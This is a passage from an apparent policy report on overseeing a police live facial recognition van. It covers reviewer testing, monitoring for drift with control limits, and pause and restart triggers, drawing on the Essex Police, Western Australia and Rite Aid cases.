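Adding a second reviewer also loses correct matches, because either reviewer can reject one. If each wrongly rejects 6%, as the passport officers did, and their errors are independent, both will accept only 88% of correct alerts. Over ten Saturdays, the van would lose about 20 of its 173 correct matches and prevent between eight and ten mistaken approaches at the rates in the table. The authorising officer might well accept that. The untrained reviewers in the experiment by Edakoth and colleagues rejected 33% of true matches, and two such reviewers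 would reject more than half of the van's correct alerts. That experiment probably overstates the problem, because it used the true pairs that the algorithms had scored lowest. However, the van's subclaim currently sets no limit on wrong rejections, so two reviewers who rejected every alert would meet it.

A better version would be:

> The two reviewers work separately, and between them they accept at most one in four false matches and at least 85% of correct ones. Any officer can stop an approach or end an encounter, and colleagues obey within ten seconds.

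### Testing ability before the first Saturday

The van's draft case relied on a trial in which officers rejected 46 of 50 inserted false matches. That is good statistical evidence, because with four errors in 50, the true rate of wrong acceptances is unlikely to be above about 17%. The evidence is much weaker if the testers chose the 50 pairs by eye, since pairs that software selects at a strict threshold are harder to tell apart.

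The false matches should come from the van's own software, at scores of 60 or more. Such matches are rare, and the National Physical Laboratory's test of Corsight's software produced only two at that setting, both caused by one volunteer. At the same rate, a laboratory that compared 180,000 custody images with one another would find about 45 such pairs. Some pairs might be one person under two names, which fingerprints would reveal.

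If both reviewers accepted the same pair no more than six times out of 45, the result would support the claim that together they reject at least three in four. At the rates in the table above, two reviewers with independent errors would be expected to both accept about two pairs, and two with identical errors about nine. The force needs to score the two together on the same pairs, because multiplying their separate error rates would assume the independence it is trying to establish.

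The mix of true and false pairs also affects the result. Only about one in 18 of the van's real alerts would be false, and people are worse at spotting something they seldom see. White and colleagues, in their 2015 paper, cite experiments in which people detected fewer mismatches when only one pair in ten was a mismatch. A test in which half the pairs are false matches will therefore overstate how well reviewers catch them. With 45 false pairs and 405 true ones, one pair in ten would be false, and the test would take just under four hours at 30 seconds a pair. The true pairs measure how often reviewers reject a correct match, and each should combine a recent street image with an old custody-style photograph.

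Testers can add time pressure by allowing less time for some pairs than for others, for example ten seconds rather than 60, and by sending two alerts at once. Hua and colleagues offer a model for this, but a force should include many more than two system errors at each speed. Some pairs should come at the end of a shift, because the van searches for eight hours and people get considerably worse at spotting mismatches during a single long session, according to research cited by Fysh and Bindemann (2018) in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*.

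How many false matches the testers need depends on how strong a claim the force wants to make. The figures below give 95% confidence and use the same reasoning as the rule of three:

| Claim about false matches that reviewers accept | Cases needed if they accept none | Cases needed if they accept one |
|---|---|---|
| Below 25% | 11 | 18 |
| Below 10% | 29 | 46 |
| Below 5% | 59 | 93 |
| Below 1% | about 300 | about 475 |

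A vendor or police force that says its reviewers catch 99% of mistakes would therefore need them to reject about 300 false matches without a single failure. Showing the same thirty pairs to ten teams would not count as 300, because every team would see the same lookalikes. A weak team is also still unacceptable when the average is good. In the 2015 passport study, individual staff scored from 20% to 85%.

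These differences between people are large and fairly stable, so the force is likely to gain more from choosing the best scorers as reviewers than from sending everyone on a short course. Telling reviewers afterwards which answers were wrong may also help, though White and colleagues describe the gains as modest.

### Inserting false alerts during a deployment

Reviewers who know they are being tested will probably be careful. The van's assurance case assumed they would be equally careful in the street, and the force can check this by inserting false alerts among the real ones.

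A test controller who is not part of the operation prepares the test cases. Each pairs a picture of a volunteer, filmed in the High Street on an earlier day, with a photograph of another volunteer who looks similar. The force tells its reviewers that these cases will appear but not when. The controller sends two every Saturday, one at a quiet time and one at a busy time. The controller also sends some staff on the test list past the camera, so that reviewers cannot assume every odd alert is a planted wrong match. The log records what both reviewers decided and how long they took.

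Over ten Saturdays this gives 20 inserted false alerts. If both reviewers accept no more than one of them, the result supports the three-in-four claim for pairs of that difficulty. Volunteers who look very alike are hard to find, so these pairs will generally be easier to tell apart than those in real false alerts. The street test is mainly evidence of whether reviewers pay attention and are willing to overrule a match, while the earlier test is evidence of whether they can spot a wrong one. Reviewers should also see similar volunteer pairs in the earlier test, because a much worse result in the street would then point to haste or deference.

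Inserting more cases would make the statistics stronger but the test less realistic. Twenty already raise the share of false alerts from about 5% to 15%. If the force inserted 300, nearly two in three alerts would be false, and reviewers would soon learn to doubt every alert.

Inserted cases can also cause reviewers to miss wanted people. The van produces about 18 real alerts in eight hours, so if each inserted case takes a minute, the chance that a real alert arrives during it is about 4%. Over 20 inserted cases, that is slightly less than one real alert on average. The software can reduce the harm by withdrawing the inserted case as soon as a real one comes in. A less visible risk is that a reviewer may dismiss a wanted person as a test, which is another reason to count wrong rejections. Commanders should not punish reviewers for individual errors, because reviewers would then be safest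 rejecting everyone.

One rule has no exceptions:

> No inserted alert may show a passer-by or lead to an approach. The software closes it when both reviewers have answered, or after 60 seconds. The officer in the street does not approach anyone until the gate has opened, and the gate never opens for an inserted alert.

Without this rule, an officer could look up from a picture of an absent volunteer and pick out a shopper in a similar coat. The police would then be using invented evidence to stop someone who had never agreed to the test, and they could not defend the stop as necessary for finding anyone. The alert has to close automatically, because a controller with a radio may be too slow. If an officer approaches someone anyway, the force should log it as a mistaken approach, apologise, and suspend the inserted tests until it knows what went wrong.

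### Testing the power to stop

A reviewer can recognise and reject a wrong match without stopping the officers who are already walking towards the person. The force therefore needs a third test to check whether a reviewer's rejection reaches officers on the street and changes what they do.

Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people overseeing a high-risk system can disregard its output and interrupt it with a stop button or something similar. On the van, a button would stop the software but not an officer, so the stop command also has to reach people by radio and phone. In rehearsals, staff who have agreed to be approached can play the wrongly matched person. In one rehearsal, the engagement officer withdraws a "yes" after colleagues have set off. In another, the most junior constable notices a missing tattoo during the identity check and ends the encounter while a sergeant, on the controller's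 instructions, argues for continuing. The controller should also test the stop command with the radio channel busy and with the phone network down.

The log should show how long after the stop command the last officer steps back. If 29 varied rehearsals all end within ten seconds, the failure rate is probably below 10%. A few rehearsals with the same confident constable would be much weaker evidence.

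Rehearsals can't reproduce a real sergeant's irritation, so the auditor should interview junior officers in private and ask when they last overruled someone and what happened afterwards. Body-worn video can also show encounters in which an officer voiced doubt and a colleague carried on. Written authority to end an encounter may have very little effect if the unit judges its staff by the number of arrests, or if officers have to explain to a superintendent why they let a wanted person go but not why they stopped the wrong person.

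## Monitoring for drift after deployment

Between the first and tenth Saturdays, the van's watchlist may grow, its photographs will age and the light may get worse. Such changes are called drift if they make earlier test results a poor guide to current performance. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* describes the same danger in robots, where evidence can stop supporting a claim when hardware, calibration or people's behaviour changes. The van's fifth subclaim is that the force checks for such changes by the end of each day.

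### What changes, and how it shows

| Change | What it can do | Where it first shows |
|---|---|---|
| Longer watchlist | False alerts rise in proportion | The number of images under each reason code |
| Ageing photographs | The system misses more listed people | The average age of the images; lower scores for correct matches |
| New or moved camera | Faces look smaller, blurred or tilted | Pixels between the eyes; the camera number in the log |
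| Light and weather | Glare, shadow, rain and hoods spoil images | Hourly brightness and blur; misses among test staff |
| Different crowd | A different share of alerts is right, errors fall on other groups, and people hide one another's faces | Faces per hour; correct alerts per 1,000 faces |
| Software update | The same score no longer means the same thing | The version number, which should prompt a new test |
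| New use | Officers act on matches for reasons the case never covered | Unfamiliar reason codes or outcomes |

The force can find several of these signs in its records without waiting for errors. London's watchlists grew by 10% between January and September 2026. The same growth in the van's watchlist would add about one false alert to the ten expected over its whole operation at a threshold of 60. That increase would be too small to detect from the alerts, but the force could see the growth by comparing the lengths of the old and new watchlists.

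Under Essex Police's procedure, staff have to consider how the light will change during the day and whether the software will still recognise someone whose face has aged since the photograph. The procedure also warns that software with too many faces to process may skip video frames to catch up, and so miss people. A count of skipped frames would therefore be a useful early warning of this problem when crowds are large.

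Ordinary variation between days can be large. In the National Physical Laboratory's test of Corsight's software, recognition at a threshold of 55 ranged from 84% to 93% across five street deployments that used the same version and settings. Chance alone would seldom produce such a wide range, which was slightly wider than the range between demographic groups. Three of the deployments were in Oxford Street within ten days, with recognition of 84%, 91% and 85%. About 3,400 people an hour passed on the 84% day and about 4,400 on the 91% day, so crowding does not explain the difference. Different volunteers took part each day, which may explain some of it.

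The difference between 84% and 93% is about two of the 20 listed people who pass the van. If the force took its baseline from one unusually good Saturday, it might mistake an ordinary Saturday's result for a fault. It should expect a wider range than NPL found, because all five of NPL's test days were sunny and the volunteers' photographs on its list were all new.

### Measuring misses with a test list

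The force can measure misses only by sending staff on its test list past the camera. The College of Policing calls this list a Blue Watchlist. Essex Police plans to monitor its system by reviewing positive alerts and operational outcomes, which would not reveal misses. A drop in correct alerts could mean that the system was missing more people or that fewer wanted people had passed the camera.

Suppose that 20 staff walk past the van at different times each Saturday, and that the system normally recognises 87% of them. It would then miss seven or more on about 1% of Saturdays. If recognition fell to 50%, roughly what Cambridge researchers found in Essex, the chance of missing seven or more would be 94%. If it fell only to 70%, the chance would be 39%. One Saturday's test can therefore detect a large drop but will often miss a moderate one, so the force has to combine results from several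 weeks to detect moderate drops.

About half of the staff in each weekly test should be the same, so that a change in the result is less likely to come from a change of faces. The rest should be new, because the system may keep recognising ten familiar people while getting worse at recognising everyone else. The staff's list photographs should be as old as those on the real list. Staff know where the camera is, so the organiser should tell some of them to wear hoods or look at their phones, and record who did. The log must also mark their alerts as tests, or the van will seem to find more wanted people than it does.

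ecda's minutes record that the Essex data ethics committee recommended a plan for regular testing of the algorithm. A test list would extend this to the cameras, the street and the weather.

### Alerts that nobody resolves

The force can be sure an alert was false only if someone identifies the passer-by. The College of Policing distinguishes alerts that staff judge true or false by eye from those they confirm after speaking to the person. Some people disappear into the crowd before an officer reaches them. Big Brother Watch reported that police in London had sometimes recorded a match as true without stopping the person.

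The Metropolitan Police log has separate columns for confirmed and unconfirmed alerts, which is good practice. Its entry for Hammersmith on 8 January 2026, for example, lists seven confirmed true alerts, one unconfirmed true alert and a false alert rate of 0%. That rate is right only if the unconfirmed alert was correct; otherwise, one alert in eight was false.

Leaving unresolved alerts out of the calculation does not solve the problem. Officers are probably less likely to pursue a doubtful match than a clear one, so false alerts may be more common among those they leave unresolved. A force should report a best case, in which all unresolved alerts were correct, and a worst case, in which all were false. Published totals allow a rough version of this:

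| Record | Alerts | Reported false | Possibly unresolved | Share false, best case | Share false, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essex, to early 2025 | 61 | 1 | 4 | 1.6% | 8.2% |
| Essex, after restarting in April 2026 | 173 | 0 | 30 | 0% | 17% |
| Western Australia trial, 2026 | 292 | 9 | 5 | 3.1% | 4.8% |

The first row comes from Biometric Update's *Essex Police reveal impressive accuracy of LFR from Corsight, Digital Barriers* (2025), which gives 57 interventions for the 61 alerts. If officers did not approach the person in the one false alert, only three other alerts are unresolved. For the second row, Biometric Update reports 143 interventions. Some of the other 30 alerts may have been repeat alerts for one person, or correct matches that officers were too busy to follow up. The third row comes from Western Australia Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology* (2026).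 Its arrests, meetings with registered sex offenders, welfare checks and incorrect alerts add up to 287. If any of these categories overlap, more than five alerts are unresolved.

The worst cases are unlikely to be true, but they show how much the published rate depends on assumptions. By the end of each day, the force should classify each alert from the van as confirmed true, confirmed false, rejected by eye or unresolved. A specialist who did not work on the deployment can then examine the pictures from the rejected and unresolved alerts before the force deletes them. This would reduce the uncertainty but not remove it, because specialists also make mistakes.

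### Telling a real rise from a bad day

At the draft threshold of 55, the van would produce an average of 3.5 false alerts on a typical Saturday. The Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare and independent events, gives the chance of any particular number:

```
chance of exactly k false alerts = e^(−m) × m^k ÷ k!
```

Here m is the expected number, e is about 2.718, and k! is the product of all whole numbers from 1 to k. For m = 3.5, the chances of nine or more add up to about 1%. The force could therefore set a control limit of nine and investigate whenever a day's count reaches it.

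This limit rarely causes a false alarm on a given day, but it often fails to detect a real change. If the false alert rate doubled to seven a day, the count would reach nine on only about 27% of Saturdays. A count below nine on one Saturday is therefore weak evidence that nothing has changed.

Adding up the counts from several Saturdays makes the check more sensitive. Each limit in the table is the lowest total that chance alone would reach no more than 1% of the time. At the approved threshold of 60, the expected count is one a day.

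| Saturdays combined | Limit at 55 | Chance of detecting a doubled rate | Limit at 60 | Chance of detecting a doubled rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 27% | 5 | 5% |
| 3 | 20 | 62% | 9 | 15% |
| 5 | 29 | 87% | 12 | 30% |
| 10 | 50 | over 99% | 19 | 62% |

Using a five-week total delays detection, because the total is complete only after the fifth Saturday, and officers may have approached several people by mistake by then. The table also shows that a stricter threshold makes a change in the rate harder to detect. A threshold of 60 produces fewer false alerts, which is better for passers-by but leaves less evidence that the rate has changed. Even after ten Saturdays, the force would have a 38% chance of missing a doubled rate.

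A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, avoids waiting for a fixed block of weeks to end. At a threshold of 55 it would work like this:

1. Start with a total of zero.
2. After each Saturday, add the number of false alerts and subtract five.
3. If the total is below zero, set it back to zero.
4. If the total reaches five, investigate.

The five in the second step lies between the normal rate of 3.5 and the doubled rate of seven, so normal Saturdays tend to lower the running total and Saturdays at the doubled rate tend to raise it. Suppose the van has 4, 2, 7, 6 and 7 false alerts on five successive Saturdays. The running total is 0, 0, 2, 3 and 5, so the force investigates after the fifth Saturday. No single day reached nine, and the five-day total of 26 is below its limit of 29 because the first two Saturdays were normal.

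With these settings, the running total would raise a false alarm in about 8% of ten-Saturday operations in which nothing changed. A daily limit of nine would do so in about 9%. If the rate doubled at the start, the running total would detect it within five Saturdays about 90% of the time, compared with 79% for the daily limit. At a threshold of 60, the technical lead would have to recalculate the amount to subtract and the level for investigation.

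All these limits assume the expected crowd of 20,000. If 30,000 people pass, the expected number of false alerts rises by half, and the limits have to rise too. The calculations also assume that false alerts are independent, but a stallholder who looks like someone on the list could walk past the van six times in a day and set off six alerts. The log should therefore show how many different people caused the false alerts as well as the total. Before the first Saturday, the force should set the limits and decide what happens when a count reaches its limit.

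### What large denominators hide

Up to February 2025, Essex recorded one false alert in 383,356 faces over 38 deployments. The false alert rate is still uncertain despite the large number of faces, because precision depends mainly on the number of false alerts. With only one, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1 in 69,000 to 1 in 15 million. At the recorded rate, Essex would have needed about 133 deployments to expect 3.5 false alerts, the number the van would expect in one Saturday at 55. A control limit based on such rare events could take years to reveal a change.

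Essex Police later told Computer Weekly that it had scanned 1.7 million faces, still with one false alert. Three more followed in August 2025, and by February 2026 the total was four in about 2.6 million. If the rate had stayed constant, there would be about a 12% chance that at least three of the four came after the first 1.7 million faces. Three in one month is a stronger warning sign, but the force found the cause by looking at the pictures, and said it was the poor quality of uploaded images. When errors are this rare, the force should investigate every one, whatever the control chart shows.

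The denominator of a false alert rate can also be wrong. Essex Police's web page gives four false alerts in 76 deployments and "more than 108,000" faces, but the force's equality assessment gives 2,586,230 faces for the same number of deployments. The lower figure must be a mistake, because the 16 deployments listed on the page add up to more than 281,000 faces. Using it makes the false alert rate look 24 times as high. The force also states on the page that the chance of a false alert is "less than 0.2%", and treats this as equivalent to fewer than one in 57,000. These rates differ about a hundredfold because, in NPL's results, the first applies to a list of 180,000 images and the second to a list of 1,800.

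Police in Western Australia ran a trial of live search from 22 June to 31 October 2026. The force reports that it scanned 1,380,882 faces in 100 deployments and received 292 alerts, nine of them incorrect. It gives the error rate as 0.00065%, which is the number of incorrect alerts as a share of all faces scanned. As a share of alerts, the error rate was 3.1%, or about one in 32. Civil Liberties Australia disputes how the police calculated the rate, according to Bot Mutiny's *WA Police Facial Recognition Trial Scanned 1.38 Million Faces* (2026).

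Interim figures from the trial show how easily chance can look like improvement. CaraComp's *Facial Recognition Bias* (2026) reports eight incorrect alerts among the first 905,117 faces, which leaves one among the remaining 475,765. The rate appears to have fallen by about three-quarters, but even if the underlying rate had stayed the same, there would have been about a 13% chance that the later period had at most one of the nine incorrect alerts.

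A single total also hides differences between crowds. At the Perth Royal Show, the cameras scanned 223,749 faces and produced 15 alerts, about one for every 15,000 faces, compared with about one for every 4,200 at the other deployments. If the rate of false alerts per face were the same everywhere, about 10% of the alerts at the show would have been false, three times the trial's average. The public results do not include the actual number of false alerts at the show.

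Bot Mutiny reports that the police commissioner, Col Blanch, said each incorrect alert led to an interaction with the person. The force says officers check every alert before anyone acts. As with the Essex and London figures, the total may therefore leave out false alerts that officers rejected on the screen. If it does, the software's false alert rate is higher than 0.00065%. The force's internal evaluation should settle this.

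A low overall error rate does not show which groups the errors affect. CaraComp reports that the police linked the first eight errors to darker skin tones, poor lighting and low-quality reference photographs, but the force's published results have no breakdown by group. The Metropolitan Police has published a breakdown by group for London. According to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*, eight of its ten false alerts in a year were for Black people, though the Met said the sample was very small and not statistically significant.

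Ten false alerts are too few to give a reliable rate, but they can be enough to show that false alerts fall unevenly across groups. Even if 40% of the people scanned had been Black, eight or more of ten independent false alerts would fall on Black people only about 1% of the time. About one Londoner in seven is Black. Compared with the makeup of the crowd, the force's conclusion would be sound only if close to half of the people it scanned were Black. The cause could be the software, the mix of people on the watchlists or both, and the force could investigate by counting how many people from each group are on its watchlists.

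### Earlier signs and their privacy cost

Match scores can reveal drift before errors become common. In NPL's results, raising the threshold by 3.5 points roughly halved false alerts, so if the scores of people who are not on the list rose by 3.5 points, false alerts would roughly double.

The van's software could count how many faces score between 50 and 60 against the list, without alerting anyone or keeping a picture. Based on NPL's figures, this range would contain about 9.5 wrong matches and one correct match each Saturday. With a one-day limit of 20, the count would detect a doubling of wrong matches about 53% of the time, compared with 5% for alerts at 60. It would not show the cause. The baseline should come from the van's own first few Saturdays, because only ten volunteers caused NPL's false alerts at 50.

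Scores for the test staff can give a similar warning about misses. If every correct match scored three points lower, this would have the same effect as raising the threshold from 60 to 63, and recognition would fall from 86.7% to 83.1%. Among 20 staff, that is less than one extra miss, but comparing each person's score with their score the week before could reveal the drop. The software has to record these scores even when they are below the threshold. Otherwise the weakest matches would be missing from the data and the average would be too high.

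Image quality is even easier to monitor. The software can save hourly averages for brightness, blur and face size, and the number of faces it rejected as too small. If images of faces get darker at four o'clock every Saturday, the force can add a light or finish earlier without waiting for the system to miss someone.

The force can do all of this without keeping pictures of passers-by, but some better measurements would require them. To find out which wanted people the system had missed, for example, the force would have to keep footage of all 20,000 passers-by and search it again, which the van's rules forbid. Essex Police deletes its watchlists and most of its software data within 24 hours and its video within 31 days, but it allows staff to keep data for an evaluation if they document it. Any such exception for the van should state what question the data will answer and when the force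 will delete it. A recording of volunteers can serve as a permanent benchmark for the software, though the recording cannot show what has changed in the street.

Checking for errors by group unavoidably involves some loss of privacy. The force has to record the ethnicity, sex and approximate age of people who cause false alerts, and an officer's guess may be wrong. The officer can ask anyone they have approached by mistake for these details, but must make clear that the person is free to refuse. The force should separate the answers from names and pictures the same day, and publish totals for the whole operation rather than for each day, since one day's figures might identify the only person stopped.

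## Deciding when to pause and what allows a restart

When a count reaches its limit, somebody has to stop the van in the High Street. The force therefore needs pause triggers, which are conditions set in advance for when it must stop using the system until a review is complete.

### Why the triggers have to come first

Suppose the van has produced five false alerts by two o'clock on the fourth Saturday. If the true rate were still one a day, this would happen on only about one Saturday in 270. But the officers are on shift until six, the van has already led them to a man wanted for rape, and each error seems to have its own explanation, such as a blurred photograph on the list or a close lookalike. The commander can see what would be lost by pausing, but doesn't yet know whom officers would next stop by mistake.

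Senior officers come under the same pressure. National police chiefs raised the match threshold for the Police National Database, then reversed the change within a month, with no agreed figure for how many lost leads would justify the reversal.

The joint Kent and Essex policy of September 2026 gives the commander on the day "absolute discretion" to suspend or end a deployment. Its examples include crowds that hide faces, bad light and events that draw officers elsewhere. The van's commander needs this discretion too, because no list of triggers can cover everything. But discretion also lets the commander carry on in conditions where a fixed trigger would require a pause.

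The trigger also has to be low enough to be reached in practice. Essex Police's revised procedure sets a limit of 1 false alert per 1,000 faces, which would allow about 34 in an average Essex deployment. In August 2025 the force paused after three false alerts in nine days, too few to have reached that limit.

### Six triggers for the van

The deadlines below are invented, like the van, and assume that it works only on Saturdays.

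| Trigger | What stops | Who can order it | Review due | Evidence needed to restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alerts reach five in a day, or 20 in all | The camera responsible, or the van if the errors came from several cameras | The officer in command | Before the next Saturday | The cause, and a test showing that the repair works. After the 20th, a revised case with a new error budget |
| Officers detain or arrest someone they had no grounds to hold | The whole van | Any officer on the operation | 72 hours | An account of every gate that failed, and rehearsals in which the repaired gates hold |
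| An officer acts before meeting a gate's conditions, outside an emergency | The use concerned, such as approaches under code W | The officer in command or the auditor | Before the next Saturday | A test alert that the gate blocks, and enough reviewers on the rota |
| Somebody changes the software or a setting without approval | Every van that received the change | The technical lead | Seven days | Proof that the approved version is back, or an independent test of the new one |
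| A test shows unequal errors beyond the limits in the case | All live search with that software | The senior officer outside the operation | 28 days | The same test, passed by the version that the force will use |
| Log entries are missing | The camera or phone concerned, or the van if nobody recovers the entries by evening | The technical lead | Before the next Saturday | The missing actions, reconstructed from video, and a log that survives a network failure |

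The senior officer outside the operation can order any of these pauses, and only that officer can end one. If a review misses its deadline, the van stays off the street.

The limit on false alerts is above zero because the force expects some, but the limit on wrongful detentions is zero because several gates must fail before one can happen. Suppose the force is 90% sure that its gates work. The chance of a wrongful detention in ten Saturdays is 2.6% if they do work and 48% if they are faulty. After one wrongful detention, the probability that the gates are faulty rises from 10% to 67% (0.1 × 0.48 ÷ (0.1 × 0.48 + 0.9 × 0.026)). These numbers are invented, but any force that is confident in its gates should lose much of that confidence after a single wrongful detention.

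The pause for unequal errors applies to everyone, even if the errors disadvantage only one group. To pause scanning for that group alone, the software would have to guess each passer-by's ethnicity, and police would be treating people differently based on that guess.

During any pause, the affected cameras have to stop scanning. If they kept scanning while officers ignored the alerts, passers-by would lose privacy without any benefit. Engineers can test a repair with volunteers when the street is closed to the public.

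Pause triggers also give people a reason to misreport. An officer who knows that a fifth false alert will end the day's use of the system may record it as unresolved. The specialist who reviews the pictures should therefore decide which alerts count toward the trigger, and an alert with no recorded outcome should count as a missing log entry.

### How Essex Police stopped and restarted

In May 2025 Big Brother Watch obtained Essex Police's equality assessment for live facial recognition. Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks* reports that experts criticised the assessment for relying on tests of other companies' software and repeating the supplier's claims about bias. Big Brother Watch's *Essex Police did not conduct “detailed” testing of facial recognition* (2025) also reported that the force had done no "formal or detailed" testing. The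 force replied that it had commissioned Cambridge University and the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) to test the system, and it kept using it.

Three false alerts followed, on 18, 23 and 26 August. The force paused on the 26th, the day of its last deployment that year.

The ICO, the data protection regulator, audited the force in November. On 20 November, officers including an assistant chief officer asked the county's data ethics committee for advice on possible bias in the algorithm, according to ecda's minutes. By 2 December, the committee knew that the two tests had produced different results and that the supplier had adjusted its software.

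The public learned of the pause only in March 2026, when the ICO published its audit. The regulator said Essex Police had to reduce the risks before deploying again. Biometric Update reports that the audit found a "reasonable" level of assurance on data protection, and that the force had escalated the risks to a working group and a strategic board. Both test reports came out the same month. By 20 March the force was preparing to resume, with revised policies and a software update (Big Brother Watch's *Essex Police to resume deploying facial recognition following bias risks* (2026)). It updated its procedure on 2 April and resumed deployments that month.

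By the end of July it had carried out 22 more deployments and scanned about 353,000 faces. The system produced 173 alerts, which led to 143 interventions and 57 arrests. The supplier, Corsight, announced these figures and said none of the matches was false.

### What set off the pause, and who knew

The force has given two reasons for stopping. Jennings, who authorises its deployments, writes that it paused to analyse the three false alerts and make corrections, but also lists the pause among the responses to the Cambridge study. The force's public summary mentions only the Cambridge study. Biometric Update gives a third explanation, that the force stopped for the ICO's audit, but the ICO says the pause came first.

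Both of the force's reasons may be true. Its summary says that the Cambridge report arrived three months before NPL's. Since the ethics committee knew both results by 2 December, the Cambridge report had probably arrived by about the start of September. The false alerts seem to have been the immediate cause of the pause, because the third happened on the same day. The Cambridge results then gave the force a reason to continue the pause.

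The people inside the force who needed to know that deployments had stopped evidently did. The minutes of the two ethics discussions do not record the stop, and the public waited almost seven months for an explanation. People whom officers had approached after alerts that summer had an obvious interest in hearing sooner that the force doubted its system. For any pause, the van's force should publish the date, extent and reason within a week.

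The force described the pause as a safeguard working. It said it had commissioned independent tests to meet its equality duty, paused use of the system when one suggested bias, worked with the supplier, taken scientific advice and revised its policies. Big Brother Watch (2026) called the episode a "fiasco". The group said the force had taken the company's claims at face value and used a system it "had not even tested", and that police had scanned 2.5 million people before the previous year's warnings were proved right.

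Both accounts are incomplete. The force had tested the system in its small trial before the first deployment, though not thoroughly. The 2.5 million were scans, and some people will have been scanned more than once. But the campaigners were right that independent street tests came after months of deployments. The force's summary also omits the three false alerts.

### Whether the restart evidence matched the reasons for stopping

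The main fix for the false alerts was stricter image limits. According to the revised procedure, the quality of the uploaded images caused all three alerts, but Jennings's descriptions clearly support this only for the alert of 18 August, when the list image was a 1.9-kilobyte file. The image of 23 August was of "reasonable quality", and the person stopped looked much like the person on the list. The image of 26 August was a side view of a missing child. A minimum face size would probably not have excluded it, and Jennings does not list a ban on side views among the changes.

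The alert on 18 August shows why a repair needs a test. A thumbnail image had caused a false alert in October 2024, and the force and Corsight then reconfigured the software to reject images below a certain quality. Jennings wrote that this would prevent a repeat. Ten months later the system accepted the 1.9-kilobyte file, which it should have rejected. Before the system restarts after such a failure, the van's technical lead should try to load 60 unsuitable images of several kinds, including side views, and the software should reject all of them.

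Corsight's record of no false matches since April is weak evidence that the repairs worked. At the rate before the pause, four in about 2.6 million faces, the force would have expected only 0.5 false alerts among 353,000 faces and had a 58% chance of seeing none. The force's web page also lists one "incorrect intervention" in a deployment with no incorrect alerts, apparently after the restart. Officers may have approached the wrong person after a correct alert, or the entry may be in the wrong column.

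The other reason for stopping was that the system recognised Black people more often than White people. On this point, the force relied on NPL's finding of no statistically significant difference, advice about the threshold from the Police Chief Scientific Adviser, and the supplier's assurance that it had reduced the disparity. The force also reviewed the outcomes of past alerts and found no disparity, but it had told the ethics committee that it could not determine whom the algorithm had missed.

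The National Physical Laboratory (NPL) measured the software's misses, but probably before the supplier updated it. Jennings dates the testing to 21 May 2025, and the supplier made its changes in response to the Cambridge report, apparently months later. NPL identifies the software only as "Apollo 4", with no build number. The force told journalists that it "sought further academic assessment" after working with the supplier, which could mean a test of the updated software or only advice on the existing results. If the May date is right, police restarted with a newer version than the one NPL tested, and no published independent test had covered it.

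The results since April are another reason to ask whether the old error rates still apply. The system produced about 1.4 alerts for every 10,000 faces before the pause and about 4.9 afterwards. The force may have chosen better locations, put more local suspects on its lists or changed how the software counts faces. Or the update may have raised match scores, so that a threshold of 55 now lets more matches through than it did in NPL's test. In that case the system might find more wanted people, but the old error rates would be unreliable.

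The clearest evidence for a restart would have come from repeating the Cambridge test with the updated software and enough people to detect the gap that caused the concern. The force could have done this with volunteers during the pause. It has since taken a step towards this, as its joint policy with Kent says that police volunteers regularly walk past the cameras at the start of a deployment to measure how many of them the system recognises. The combined results from many deployments could show whether the gap has closed.

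The system's use also widened with the restart. The revised procedure allows police to list missing people at medium risk as well as high risk, although a missing child's photograph had caused the strongest of the August mismatches. Staff must check the quality of such images. By September the joint policy also covered Kent. A force can justify such changes, but it should make them only after it has shown that the restarted system works reliably in its original use. Otherwise it will be hard to tell which change caused the next error.

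### Who outside the force can stop it

From December 2027, Article 26(5) of the EU's AI Act will require organisations that use a high-risk system to monitor it. If an organisation has reason to think that using the system according to its instructions may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and, without undue delay, inform the supplier or distributor and the market surveillance authority.

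Essex Police would have had to report its pause under that rule if it judged the unequal recognition to be such a risk. It is less clear whether the rule would cover the August mismatches, because the duty concerns use "in accordance with the instructions", and a force that loads unsuitable photographs may be breaking those instructions, which the Act treats as a separate failing. Article 26(5) also sets no error count for requiring a suspension and no test for ending one, so a European police force would still need a table like the van's.

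The injunctions in the Home Office's plans would constrain a police force from outside. A court order would be hard to ignore, but the new watchdog would first need to discover the problem and gather evidence, so an injunction would be a poor way to stop a van on the afternoon of its fifth false alert. It would be most useful against a force that ignores its own triggers for a pause, and the case for seeking one would be stronger if those triggers were public.

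In an older example of an imposed stop, the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, announced an order in December 2023 banning the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using face recognition for surveillance for five years. The commission alleged that Rite Aid had used it in hundreds of shops between 2012 and 2020 without reasonable safeguards, and that staff had followed, searched or accused customers after false matches. In less than a week, the system reported one person more than 900 times in over 130 shops across the country. Nobody could have made all those visits, so a simple trigger that detected impossible journeys would have exposed the fault within hours.

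Rite Aid disputed the allegations and said it had stopped using the technology more than three years earlier. The ban therefore came too late to protect anyone from the original system, but it prevented a quick return. The order also required the company to delete the images and any algorithms built from them. It would have to test any similar system it used later for errors, and shut it down if it could not control the risks. Rite Aid closed its last shops in October 2025, so nobody will see how well those restart conditions work there. In December 2024 the commission also acted against a supplier, IntelliVision, which it accused of claiming without adequate evidence that its face recognition software was free of racial and gender bias. IntelliVision agreed to stop making unsupported claims.

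### Weighing a pause against carrying on

Essex Police made about 120 arrests in its first year of deployments, or ten a month, so a seven-month pause may have prevented or delayed about 70 arrests. If deployments had continued at the earlier rates, the force would have scanned another 1.5 million faces and had about two more false alerts.

The main issue is that the force had evidence that its system caught Black suspects more reliably than White ones, and each further deployment would have extended that inequality. Those totals seem to favour carrying on, but they leave this out. The 70 arrests are also an inexact measure of the benefit, because police would have found some of the suspects by other means. Corsight says, however, that the force could not have made the 143 later interventions with its former methods. Big Brother Watch points out that the Cambridge researchers found no noticeable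 effect on crime during or after deployments.

A narrower pause might have been less disruptive. If the false alerts had been the only problem, the force could have removed every side view and poor image from its lists, tested the filter and resumed within a week or two. Unequal recognition required a longer pause because the force could not rely on changes to the lists to fix it.

How much the force loses to needless pauses of the van depends on where it sets the trigger. The table assumes that the van produces one false alert a day at the approved threshold of 60, and that each needless pause cancels the following Saturday's deployment, which would have found about 17 people on the van's list.

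| False alerts in a day that stop the van | Chance of a needless pause in ten Saturdays | Listed people missed because of needless pauses | Chance of a pause if the rate has doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
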